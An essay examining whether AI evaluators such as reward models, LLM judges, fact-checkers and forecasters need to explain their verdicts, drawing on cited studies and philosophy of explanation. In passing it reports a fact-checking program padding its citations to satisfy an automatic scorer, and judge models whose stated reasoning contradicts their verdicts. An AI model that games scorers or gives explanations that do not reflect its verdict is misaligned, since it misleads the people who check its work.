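# Whether AI evaluators need to explain their verdicts on quality and truth

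## What does it mean to require an explanation from an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the quality or truth of content written by a person or another AI system. Its verdict can be a label such as "false", a score, a ranking or a probability. Evaluators check claims in the news, grade answers, rank chatbots and supply the signal that developers use to train new models. Some write out their reasons, while others output only a number. People disagree about whether reasons are necessary, partly because "explanation" can refer to several different things and "required" has at least three senses.

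### Kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for the quality of the response, without producing any text. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers, receives the number as a reward and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), engineers usually add a linear layer to a pretrained language model and train it on pairs of responses to give the better response in each pair the higher score. In the standard (Bradley–Terry) version, if one response scores two points higher than another, the probability that it is the better one is about 88%.

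In the setup *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, a generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes an explanation, and then names A or B. The reward is the log-probability of that last token. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), training typically rewards the model only for choosing correctly between A and B, so a bad critique that ends in the right letter still gets the full reward.

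An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to evaluate text. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the type of evaluation (one item, a pair or a list), the criteria, the item itself and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, and possibly an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A typical prompt, from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), asks for detailed written feedback and then a whole number from 0 to 4.

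An automated fact-checker takes in a claim, looks for evidence and outputs a label such as "supported" or "refuted". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a written justification as a fourth step, which only "explainable" fact-checking adds to the basic three.

A forecasting system takes a question about a future event and gives a probability before the correct answer exists. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a test in which each model received only the text of a question from the prediction market Polymarket, could not search for information, and returned a number.

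### One claim, four outputs

Suppose a city councillor posts that "new bus lanes cut journey times by 40%". The source is a transport report that covers six routes and gives 40% for one of them. An evaluator could return any of the following:

1. Probability that the claim is true: 0.1.
2. The report covers six routes. The 40% figure belongs to one of them. The claim is about the bus lanes in general. Verdict: misleading.
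3. Verdict: misleading. The 40% figure belongs to one route of six.
4. A passage from the report: "Of the six routes, one recorded a 40% cut in journey times."

A reader can act on the bare probability, for instance by sending every post below 0.2 to a human editor. Someone with a few thousand such numbers and the correct answers can also work out how far to trust the system. But a councillor who objects to the 0.1 has no reasoning to dispute, because the number would look the same whether the system had found the table of six routes or had merely learned that round percentages in political posts tend to be wrong. The number also can't express the verdict that fits best here, conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real-world claims built from the work of fact-checking organisations, has a separate label for that verdict,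 which includes technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context.

In the second output the reasons come before the verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has already written feeds into the next token. Such prior reasoning can therefore change the verdict. A reader can go through it and find the bad step, if the evaluator has, say, taken six routes for sixteen. A justification that follows the verdict comes too late to change it, even if the wording is identical. The reader can still test the argument on its merits, but learns less about how the evaluator got there. (Whether prior reasoning really did the work is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the verdict.)

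In some systems, the justification certainly did not produce the verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes an entry in a competition whose organisers supply a claim, the rating that professional fact-checkers gave it, and source documents. The program then writes a full fact-checking article to support that rating. This is legitimate, since people had already checked the claim, but nothing in the design would stop the program from arguing for the opposite rating if someone entered that instead.

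The quoted passage, by contrast, is evidence, because a reader can inspect it without relying on the evaluator's argument. But the evaluator chose the passage, and quoting the 40% figure without the words "of the six routes" would lead most readers to side with the councillor. A citation is weaker evidence than a quotation. Truong and Tian's program sets aside documents that look empty or irrelevant, then adds a sentence listing them as sources "consulted but could not be accessed", so that the automatic scorer counts them. Truong and Tian acknowledge that this reflects no real engagement with the documents. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Transparency of Machine Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, removed citations from machine-written explanations and asked crowd workers to restore them to their original places. When people had picked the evidence, the workers found GPT-3.5's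 explanations more helpful than GPT-4's (72 against 67 out of 100) but restored GPT-3.5's citations less well (0.52 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect).

### Whose reasons, and whether they decide anything

Now suppose a chatbot made the bus-lane claim and showed its working: the report found a 40% cut, so the lanes cut journey times by 40%. That working is also an explanation, but the author model wrote it, so it is part of what the evaluator must judge. An evaluator can depend heavily on the author's reasons and offer none of its own. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of an author model's reasoning. Developers built such models because, as Pan and colleagues note, a language model can reach a correct answer by incorrect steps. Another evaluator might write a page defending its verdict on a one-word answer. Legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can check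 an answer from what is written, mostly concerns the author's text.

Neither kind of explanation makes up for a missing source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three LLM judges different amounts of material on seven benchmarks. They found that the material mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. An evaluator that receives the chatbot's working without the transport report cannot learn about the other five routes.

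An evaluator can also give reasons that don't determine its verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checker on the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the key passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. When they gave ten judge models identical evidence, eight produced contradictions of this kind, 27 in all. In 19 of these, the model's assessment of the passages pointed to the correct label but its verdict did not.

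A designer can rule this out by computing the verdict from the reasons. In the method of Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, a second trained model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines them. The claim itself starts at 0.5. With one argument on each side the formula reduces to

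strength of claim = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack).

Suppose the supporting argument (the report does contain a 40% cut) scores 0.4 and the attacking one (that cut is on one route of six) scores 0.9. The claim then scores 0.25. Scores up to one third count as false and scores of two thirds or more count as true, so the verdict is "false". If the councillor persuades a reviewer that the attack deserves only 0.5, the claim rises to 0.45 and the verdict becomes "uncertain". An objection to a reason therefore has a definite effect on the verdict. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) set out this property formally for an earlier version of the method.

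The guarantee covers little beyond the arithmetic. The 0.9 comes from a neural network with no reason given, and the arguments need not rest on any retrieved document. The method was about as accurate as predicting labels directly, at least with the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests. Its best variant got 67.7% of verdicts right on one test set, against 65.9% for the best model that predicted labels directly. On AVeriTeC, the direct model was slightly more accurate.

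Checklists show the same distinction more simply. In *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges answer yes or no to each criterion on a list, and the score is the share of criteria that a model's responses meet. The paper compares this with a protocol in which the judge uses a checklist only as guidance and returns a single score from 1 to 10. A reader can recompute the first score from the answers, but the second may have little to do with the checklist.

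### Ground truth, accuracy, agreement and calibration

Ground truth is the correct answer used to score a verdict. If the report gives the 40% figure for only one of six routes, the ground truth for "all six routes became 40% faster" is "false". The councillor's sentence is vaguer, so somebody has to decide how much to read into it, as is usually the case outside mathematics. When a second set of annotators relabelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.619 after correcting for chance. With four possible labels, that means the old and new labels matched for about 71 of the 100 claims.

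Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, so 80 correct verdicts on 100 claims make 80%. The figure means little without a baseline. In the sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 were refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, and their fact-checker scored 65%. (It did far better than that program on accuracy averaged over the four labels, 57.6% against 25%.)

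Agreement is the share of cases in which the evaluator and human raters give the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. If the raters and the evaluator all looked only at the 40% figure, they would agree perfectly about the bus lanes and all be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early work on LLM judges relied mainly on correlation with human ratings, which often came from vague instructions and shifting definitions. Agreement among AI judges has the same weakness. With *Prosa*'s checklist scoring, three judges ranked 16 chatbots in exactly the same order, whereas with single scores one pair of judges matched on only 7 of the 16 places. But a checklist that leaves out something important would mislead all three. The developers had also used the three judges' verdicts on those same chatbots to help decide which criteria to drop, and before that filtering the judges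 matched on 14 places.

An evaluator that gives probabilities is well calibrated if about 7 in 10 of the claims it rates at 0.7 turn out to be true. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the bus-lane claim is false, a probability of 0.1 scores 0.01 and a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81. An evaluator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. A forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual estimates rather than shading them. But a program can get a low score without using the question at all. If one event in ten happens, a program that always answers 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09.

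### Three meanings of "required"

Someone who insists that an AI evaluator must explain its verdicts may mean that it would get more of them wrong if it didn't. This is a claim about accuracy, which can be tested by running the same evaluator with and without written reasoning and scoring both sets of verdicts against ground truth.

They may instead mean that other people could not check the evaluator without an explanation. Testing this requires having people or weaker models check the verdicts, then counting how many wrong ones they catch and how many they accept (accepting a wrong AI verdict is called overreliance). Or they may mean that the councillor is owed a reason before a platform labels the post "misleading". That is a moral or legal claim. Some facts are relevant to it, such as whether the councillor could use the reason in an appeal, but measuring the evaluator's accuracy cannot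 establish it.

People often treat evidence for one of these as if it settled another. For example, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of getting yes-or-no verdicts from a very small language model. A probe, which is a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and produces no text, scored 0.741 against the reference labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's written verdicts scored 0.394. Written output therefore seems unnecessary for that judge, though the reference labels came from GPT-4o and the result only measures agreement with them. It doesn't show whether a person could spot the probe's mistakes, and if anything, the probe gives that person less information to work with.

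A rule that makes verdicts easier to check can also make them less accurate. The fact-checker of Pavlíček and colleagues accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has marked at least one passage as evidence for that verdict, and it runs an extra review on claims that seem to report somebody's words. Verdicts that fail either test become "not enough information". On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, these rules cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Most of the loss came from the extra review. A claim about revenue that "goes to states", for example, triggered it because the program mistook "states" for a verb of speech. A newsroom might accept the loss to have a passage behind every firm verdict, but it couldn't justify the rules by saying they made this system more accurate.

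A good record also doesn't settle what explanation people are owed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. That is strong evidence about the AI forecasters' accuracy, but a shopkeeper whose insurer raised the premium because of such a forecast could accept all of it and still ask why. If the insurer only had to give reasons, it could send a letter that a program wrote to fit a verdict already decided, as Truong and Tian's program does. The letter would not change the forecast's accuracy.

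## Does a reliable evaluator still need to give reasons?

Suppose the evaluator that rated the bus-lane post outputs only a label, and that over a long record 95% of its labels have been right. A newsroom could rely on those labels without an explanation, as a nurse relies on a thermometer, or refuse to use the evaluator until somebody can say why a post got its label. Philosophers have argued over this choice for years, mostly in the context of medical AI, and some of what holds for diagnoses doesn't hold for verdicts on claims and arguments.

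### The case for results alone

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors should prefer the more accurate diagnostic system even if nobody can explain its output. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody understood at first. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

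London also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. If an opaque system misses 50 tumours in a thousand and an interpretable one misses 80, insisting on the interpretable one leaves 30 more patients undiagnosed. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use the same phrase against those who always put accuracy first.

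Hatherley and colleagues doubt that requiring interpretable models sacrifices as much accuracy as London supposed. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that simple models often match complex ones when the data come as naturally meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. An evaluator that reads free text has no such data, so Rudin's point hardly applies to it. But the comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) observe in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Unlike an old trial of aspirin, which still applies, a test of an LLM judge covers only the version tested.

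The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want explanations as a means to other goals, which they can reach without explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, discusses three of these goals. One is justification, since a newsroom should have good grounds for believing a verdict before it acts. Krishnan answers with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if they don't know how vision works. Buijsman doesn't dispute this as an account of belief, but he argues that whether to *use* a system is a different question, which depends on what happens when people act on its output.

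Another goal is to detect discrimination, and Krishnan says the distribution of outcomes is enough for that. If an evaluator marks true posts by one party's councillors as misleading twice as often as true posts by the other's, a table of verdicts will show it. This is a good answer, and written reasons would often do worse, since an evaluator can be biased without ever mentioning the party. But the table needs many cases with known answers, and a councillor can't use it to find out whether bias affected one particular verdict.

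The last goal is to reconcile a person's judgement with the system's when they disagree. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman replies that people who saw scores for the importance of each feature performed little or no better. This evidence also counts against his own view, because such scores are a standard form of explanation. He argues that the people in these studies didn't come to understand the system any better, so we can learn little from them about the effects of real understanding. He may be right, but if an explanation only counts as proper when it helps, no experiment could count against his view.

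The most developed version of the case is the computational reliabilism of Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They start by objecting to transparency itself. Suppose an opaque algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second program explains its output in terms of the size, shape and colour of the mole. The second program may ignore variables that mattered or group cases misleadingly, and its user can't survey its workings either, so the opacity has moved to the second program. They argue that belief in the diagnosis is justified by evidence, from outside the algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable.

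They mean more by this than a high test score. In Durán's later formulation, which Buijsman quotes, people must specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators". These come from formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts and the culture of a research field. For a fact-checker, formal methods would include checking that the code does what its designers intended, which might have caught the rule that treated "states" as a verb of speech. Metrics would include whether the verdict stays the same when the claim is reworded without changing its meaning. Experts can also reject a system that scores well. Buijsman's example is a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It may do well on a test, but experts would reject it because they know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

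That example shows a difficulty for the theory. Experts can reject the face-rating system because they know what it bases its ratings on. Nobody knows what determines the verdicts of an evaluator that reads whole posts and may have learned to count round percentages against them. To apply the indicator, someone would have to find out at least roughly what the verdicts depend on, which is part of what critics of opacity wanted. Véliz and colleagues point to a sentence in which Durán and Jongsma call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, even though their main thesis is that reliabilism does not require it.

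Their objection to transparency is sound, but it applies only to explanations of what happened inside the system. If an evaluator writes "the report covers six routes and the 40% figure belongs to one of them", a reader can check the report, whether or not the sentence describes the evaluator's computation. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement a good one. They complain that research on explainable AI mostly pursues explanations. A justification is usually more useful to someone who wants to know whether the bus-lane post is misleading.

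### How long does reliability last?

Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned, correctly, to rate unclear scans as more serious when they come from a postal district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates those scans the same way, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Nobody notices, because a patient who didn't need the operation looks just like one whom it saved. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could expose the error, and that the indicators proposed by Durán and Jongsma would not.

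A stated reason might have exposed the problem sooner. If the output had included the words "district with elevated risk", a local doctor who knew about the factory could have recognised that this was no longer true and objected on the first day, without understanding the algorithm. This depends on the system reporting the premise it actually used, and an evaluator could instead give a plausible explanation based on the scan. The example therefore supports asking for reasons, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons will be the real ones.

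An evaluator of news claims is more exposed to such changes than a cancer test. The facts it relies on go out of date, and the people whose claims it judges can adapt. For example, a press officer who learns that a platform's checker marks down claims with round percentages can write 39.7% instead of 40%.

Accuracy figures can also hide value judgments. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may rest on assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for how many extra months of life, and neither patient nor doctor can find out what those assumptions are. Similarly, an LLM judge that scores essays must weigh clarity against originality. It may agree with a panel of teachers nine times in ten and still weigh the two in a way the school would reject if it knew.

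Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, holding that reliable results justify a belief but that a doctor needs further moral deliberation before acting on it. Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and moral judgment are hard to separate, since even a diagnosis may assume a view of what a normal body is. In evaluation they are hardly ever separate, because calling something "misleading" already criticizes it and giving a grade is a decision about a student.

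### What people do with an accurate system

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sees opacity in medicine as a problem insofar as it threatens models' ability to generalise to new settings or the quality of the decisions clinicians and machines make together. Buijsman focuses mainly on these joint decisions. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but points out that an AI system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

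Buijsman's example of people trusting a system too little is an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Participants judged whether a hotel review was deceptive, saw the output of an AI system with 86% accuracy, and could then change their answer. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Buijsman reports that they got 55.5% right without the system's help and 53.9% with it. He says the system's accuracy made no difference because participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with it.

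Stubbornness alone can't explain why people's accuracy fell. A review is either deceptive or not, so in every disagreement exactly one side is right. Suppose the system was right about 86% of the reviews these people saw, and they gave way in a random 28% of disagreements. Their accuracy would have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 points, to 64%. It fell instead, so either they gave way mostly when the system was wrong, or the figures come from groups or sets of reviews that weren't comparable. Buijsman is right that an accurate adviser doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but these figures don't show why the advice failed here.

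The other study, by Dell'Acqua (2022), concerns people who stop paying attention. It had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on the task, clicked less, and did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker system, because they thought for themselves, and worse with the stronger one. They did especially badly with a system that made perfect predictions, even though they could have simply followed them.

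These studies don't show that people need explanations, because neither compares advice with reasons to advice without them. Dell'Acqua compares systems of different accuracy, and the figures Buijsman takes from Schemmer and colleagues compare people with and without AI advice. The studies show that people relied on AI poorly, and explanations are only one possible remedy. An employer could plant candidates with known answers among the 44 to keep recruiters alert. If a system is much more accurate than its users, the employer could also stop asking them to overrule it, which might have produced 86% accuracy in the hotel-review task. Buijsman cites a few experiments in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance and others in which explanations had almost no effect, and he calls the evidence limited.

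The argument from reliance also doesn't apply when no person reads the verdict before it is used. A scalar reward model that scores millions of responses in a training run, for example, has no reader who could become lazy or stubborn. It would need to give reasons only if they improved its scores or helped the engineers who inspect it later.

Buijsman also argues, relying less on psychology, that institutions improve when people contest bad decisions and someone finds out what went wrong. The councillor might accept every fact in the transport report and still dispute the inference, arguing for instance that "misleading" should mean more than leaving out five routes. An accuracy figure or a list of data sources would not show the councillor which inference to dispute. Developers also need to know what caused an error before they can repair it. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full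 moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess why from the shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman concedes that it may be partly wishful thinking to expect explanations to lead to targeted repairs, because developers often have few ways to fix a network besides retraining it. The argument about contesting decisions is therefore stronger than the one about repairs.

He finds no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that still produces better results once people have been using it. He also endorses arguments from autonomy and legitimacy, which concern what people are owed regardless of the results. In his view, the final decision must be explainable, and that is possible with an opaque system in the right role. He describes an AI system for sepsis that proposes hypotheses and suggests tests but doesn't say whether the patient has it. The doctor then uses the test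 results to explain the diagnosis. At a health insurer, a system scores incoming claims and the company automatically pays those with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without seeing any AI output, so every rejection is made by a person who can explain it.

A newsroom could copy this design by having an opaque evaluator pick out posts that deserve attention and a journalist read the transport report and write the verdict. But the insurance design works because a wrongly approved claim harms only the insurer, whereas a wrongly approved post misleads its readers, who can't contest a check that never took place. The employee's explanation is also incomplete. If the system sends claims from one neighbourhood to human review more often, people there will receive more rejections, even though each rejection has a valid reason. The design also loses most of the appeal of AI evaluators, because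 a person still has to do the reading.

### Who can vouch for an opaque system?

Scientists rely every day on results they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that research teams divide their labour so finely that no member could vouch for the whole result, so they have to trust one another. Trust in her sense is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, as when a colleague fakes data. Only someone who can answer for their conduct is a suitable object of trust. Scientists may also use instruments they don't understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that no one can do this for an opaque AI system, because the system can't take responsibility and its developers don't know how it reached a given output. Scientists who use its results are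 therefore relying on it blindly.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of responsibility, because she seems to require that a person who answers for a system fully understand how it works inside. Peters proposes that it is enough to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He gives the example of parents, who answer for the damage a three-year-old does without understanding the child's brain. This is one of his weaker examples, because Koskinen's question is about grounds for belief, and the parents' liability determines who pays for the damage without giving anyone a reason to believe what the child says.

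His stronger point is that scientists don't understand their own minds either. If vouching for a process required knowing everything that influenced it, no researcher could vouch for their own judgement, and human science would fail the test too.

Koskinen answered that a scientist can at least describe, on request, the basis of a classification, so that others can assess it. Peters (2024), *Living with Uncertainty*, gives the counterexample of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify the diagnosis, she points to the amyloid plaques in one region and cites her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her previous diagnoses. Peters argues that an opaque model with an explanation tool could in principle provide the same kinds of justification. Developers can also test whether the tool is right, for example by masking the features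 it highlights and seeing whether the model's performance drops.

The neuroradiologist's training and past accuracy are reasons to believe her in general. Only the plaques are evidence about this patient, and a colleague can check them on the scan without knowing how radiologists think. If her answer is satisfying because it points to evidence about the case that others can check, an evaluator could do the same by quoting the relevant passage from the transport report, however it reached its verdict.

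The two philosophers are closer than the exchange suggests. Peters denies that he thinks reliability is enough. His conditions for trusting developers include accuracy, expert validation, collaboration with scientists and continued monitoring, but also explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent and "sufficiently faithful" to the model's processing. He leaves scientists and developers to decide how faithful is sufficient, and expects the answer to vary with the stakes. He rejects the demand for full transparency, and allows that a source may stay entirely opaque if it only suggests ideas that people then test by other means. On that view, an evaluator that picks out suspicious papers for a reviewer needs less explanation than one that rejects them.

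The exchange reflects an older complaint that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. If we accept a judge's or an editor's verdict despite this, we should not reject a machine's for the same failing. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reports that Zerilli and colleagues conclude that many proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard than is normal or necessary, while Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that the standards may differ and think the higher standard is appropriate.

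There are grounds for treating human and AI evaluators differently, even if the reasons people give are often invented. An editor who explains a verdict by saying "we mark any claim that generalises from a single case" has made a commitment that colleagues can hold her to. Peters grants that people can bring their later conduct into line with their explanations and that current explanation tools can't, although he thinks developers can do it for them. One model may also judge claims for thousands of newsrooms, so a quirk that would affect only one newsroom if an editor had it could affect all of them.

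Some checks are much easier to run on a machine than on a person. A tester can give an AI evaluator the same post 500 times with the councillor's party changed and count how often the verdict flips. Testers can't do this with a human editor, who would remember the post. So it seems reasonable to test an AI evaluator more than a person, but that doesn't by itself mean requiring it to explain more.

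### Choosing between experts

Ross thinks both sides have picked the wrong comparison. We expect ordinary people to explain their reasoning in terms that most others can follow, but we don't expect this of specialists. A patient can't follow an oncologist's full reasoning without similar training, but defers to it anyway. This is sensible because licensing boards and medical schools vouch for the doctor, so the patient doesn't have to assess the evidence. Ross concludes that transparency is often a stand-in for trustworthiness, which people might establish in other ways.

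Where the stakes are ethically significant, she would allow opaque AI only under three conditions, which she adapts from the philosopher John Hardwig's account of deference to experts. The conditions are that neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale in question, that transparent models can't practically do it, and that nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available. She expects many existing uses to fail these conditions. A platform that receives a million posts a day may well meet them when it decides which posts to fact-check first, but not when the councillor appeals, because a person can read one transport report in an afternoon.

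Someone who defers to experts has to choose between them when they disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably make that choice between two experts. The novice can't judge their arguments directly, because the arguments rest on premises that only an expert can assess. Goldman considered five sources of evidence that might help: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

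Suppose two AI evaluators disagree about a claim in pharmacology, and a journalist with no training in the subject has to pick one. Goldman allowed that a novice may learn something from how experts debate, for instance if one meets every objection and the other evades them. This is poor evidence with language models, because they can easily produce a fluent rebuttal to anything. Credentials for them barely exist yet, and a test certificate would apply to only one version of a model.

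Counting how many evaluators agree is risky because they may not have judged independently, a problem Goldman also discussed. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose two evaluators are each right 80% of the time on true-or-false claims, with as many true claims as false ones. If their errors are independent, a verdict they share is right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If one copies the other, their shared verdict is still right only 80% of the time. Models that learned from much the same text, or from one another's output, fall somewhere between these cases, and a novice can't tell how independent their errors are.

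That leaves the experts' track records. Goldman argued that novices can assess these, despite the apparent circularity of checking statements they can't judge, because some statements become checkable later. A layperson can't verify an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether the sky goes dark.

### When can a track record replace reasons?

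Events settle forecasting questions almost as clearly as they settle the prediction of an eclipse, so a record like the one Wilson reported is informative even if no forecaster wrote a rationale. A record of fact-checks is different because people had to decide what the right labels were, and a second set of annotators often disagrees with the first, as happened with AVeriTeC. If an evaluator scored 95% against one set of labels, the score would partly reflect how well it had learned the annotators' habits. For a judgement such as "this essay is better", there may never be an outcome to check against.

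An evaluator's track record is also a guide only to cases like those in it. Suppose an evaluator gets 94% of ordinary claims right but only 20% of claims that cherry-pick true figures. If one claim in twenty is cherry-picked, its overall accuracy is about 90%. If press officers learn that cherry-picking gets through and half of all claims become cherry-picked, accuracy falls to 57%, though the evaluator has not changed. A newsroom could catch this by scoring the two kinds of claim separately, but it would first have to suspect a difference. Reading a few of the evaluator's written justifications could raise that suspicion.

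Somebody also has to count the errors, including those the verdicts hide. If journalists review only the posts that the evaluator flags, they will find its false alarms but miss every false claim it let through. The unnecessary operations that followed the factory's closure stayed hidden in a similar way. Checking a random sample of all cases, flagged or not, avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large if errors are rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, an evaluator that makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases could still be wrong about 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 wrong verdicts a day if it judges a million posts daily.

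Even a good record of an evaluator's accuracy may not help people decide how much to trust it. Buijsman reports an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's observed accuracy had a clearer effect, but people who saw the model get only 55% right still agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. A published score therefore protects people less than it seems to, unless an institution acts on it for them, for instance by withdrawing an evaluator whose accuracy drops below a threshold.

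Scoring an evaluator also requires people who can still work out the right answer. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that language models reliably pass on information whose basis people established earlier, but that people who accept the answers without understanding that basis gradually lose the ability to judge them. Hila supports this with philosophical argument rather than measurements. The practical worry is that a newsroom that dismisses its fact-checkers because the evaluator is right 95% of the time will soon have no way of knowing whether that figure still holds.

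Strategic judgements are the hardest case. Suppose a city asks an AI analyst whether to build a tram line or more bus lanes. The analyst could earn some trust by forecasting passenger numbers and costs for other cities' projects more accurately than the consultants. It would be unfair to dismiss it because its advice is hard to verify, since that is just as true of human strategists, many of whom would refuse to be tested. But if nobody can readily test such judgements, it's unclear how the city would become confident enough to act on them, especially as it will build one option and never see how the other would have turned out. The recommendation also depends on how the analyst weighs journey times against noise, rents and the disruption of construction. A record of accurate passenger forecasts is a reason to trust the analyst's next passenger forecast, but not its view of how much a quiet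 street is worth, which the council can't even discuss unless the analyst states it.

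## Who already demands explanations, and on what grounds?

Some philosophers think that institutions owe people reasons even when a verdict is correct. Buijsman, who argues mostly from outcomes, agrees. European law, fact-checking practice and the new rules of at least one scientific conference already require reasons, though on different grounds.

### Reasons owed whatever the accuracy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to present their interests to the people who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution. She has in mind institutions that people can't easily leave, such as the labour market. A job applicant who knows the rules can adapt to them in advance and object afterwards if an employer misapplied them.

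Much of the second use depends on mistakes, which a perfect evaluator wouldn't make. But the applicant would still need to know the rules to plan ahead, and might think a rule unfair even if the employer applied it correctly. Vredenburgh therefore asks for both the rules that led to the decision and the justification for those rules, and an accuracy figure supplies neither. However, she holds that an interest creates a right only if other people can meet it at a tolerable burden to themselves, so a very large loss of accuracy could defeat the claim to an explanation.

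In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Bram Vaassen argues that people need explanations to steer their own lives. Someone rejected forty times by an opaque hiring program can't tell whether to take a language course, move to another city or leave the profession. Even if all forty rejections were correct, the person doesn't know what caused them. This argument therefore supports only explanations that identify something to act on, and it applies only where the decision matters a great deal to the person's plans.

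Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who exercise power need the authority to do so and must follow proper procedures. A judge who takes a bribe to convict a guilty man abuses the court's power, even though the verdict is right. Lazar also argues that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power meet these conditions. They can't tell if a platform uses an evaluator that nobody can explain. On this view, the platform owes an explanation to the public as well as to the person whose post it labelled.

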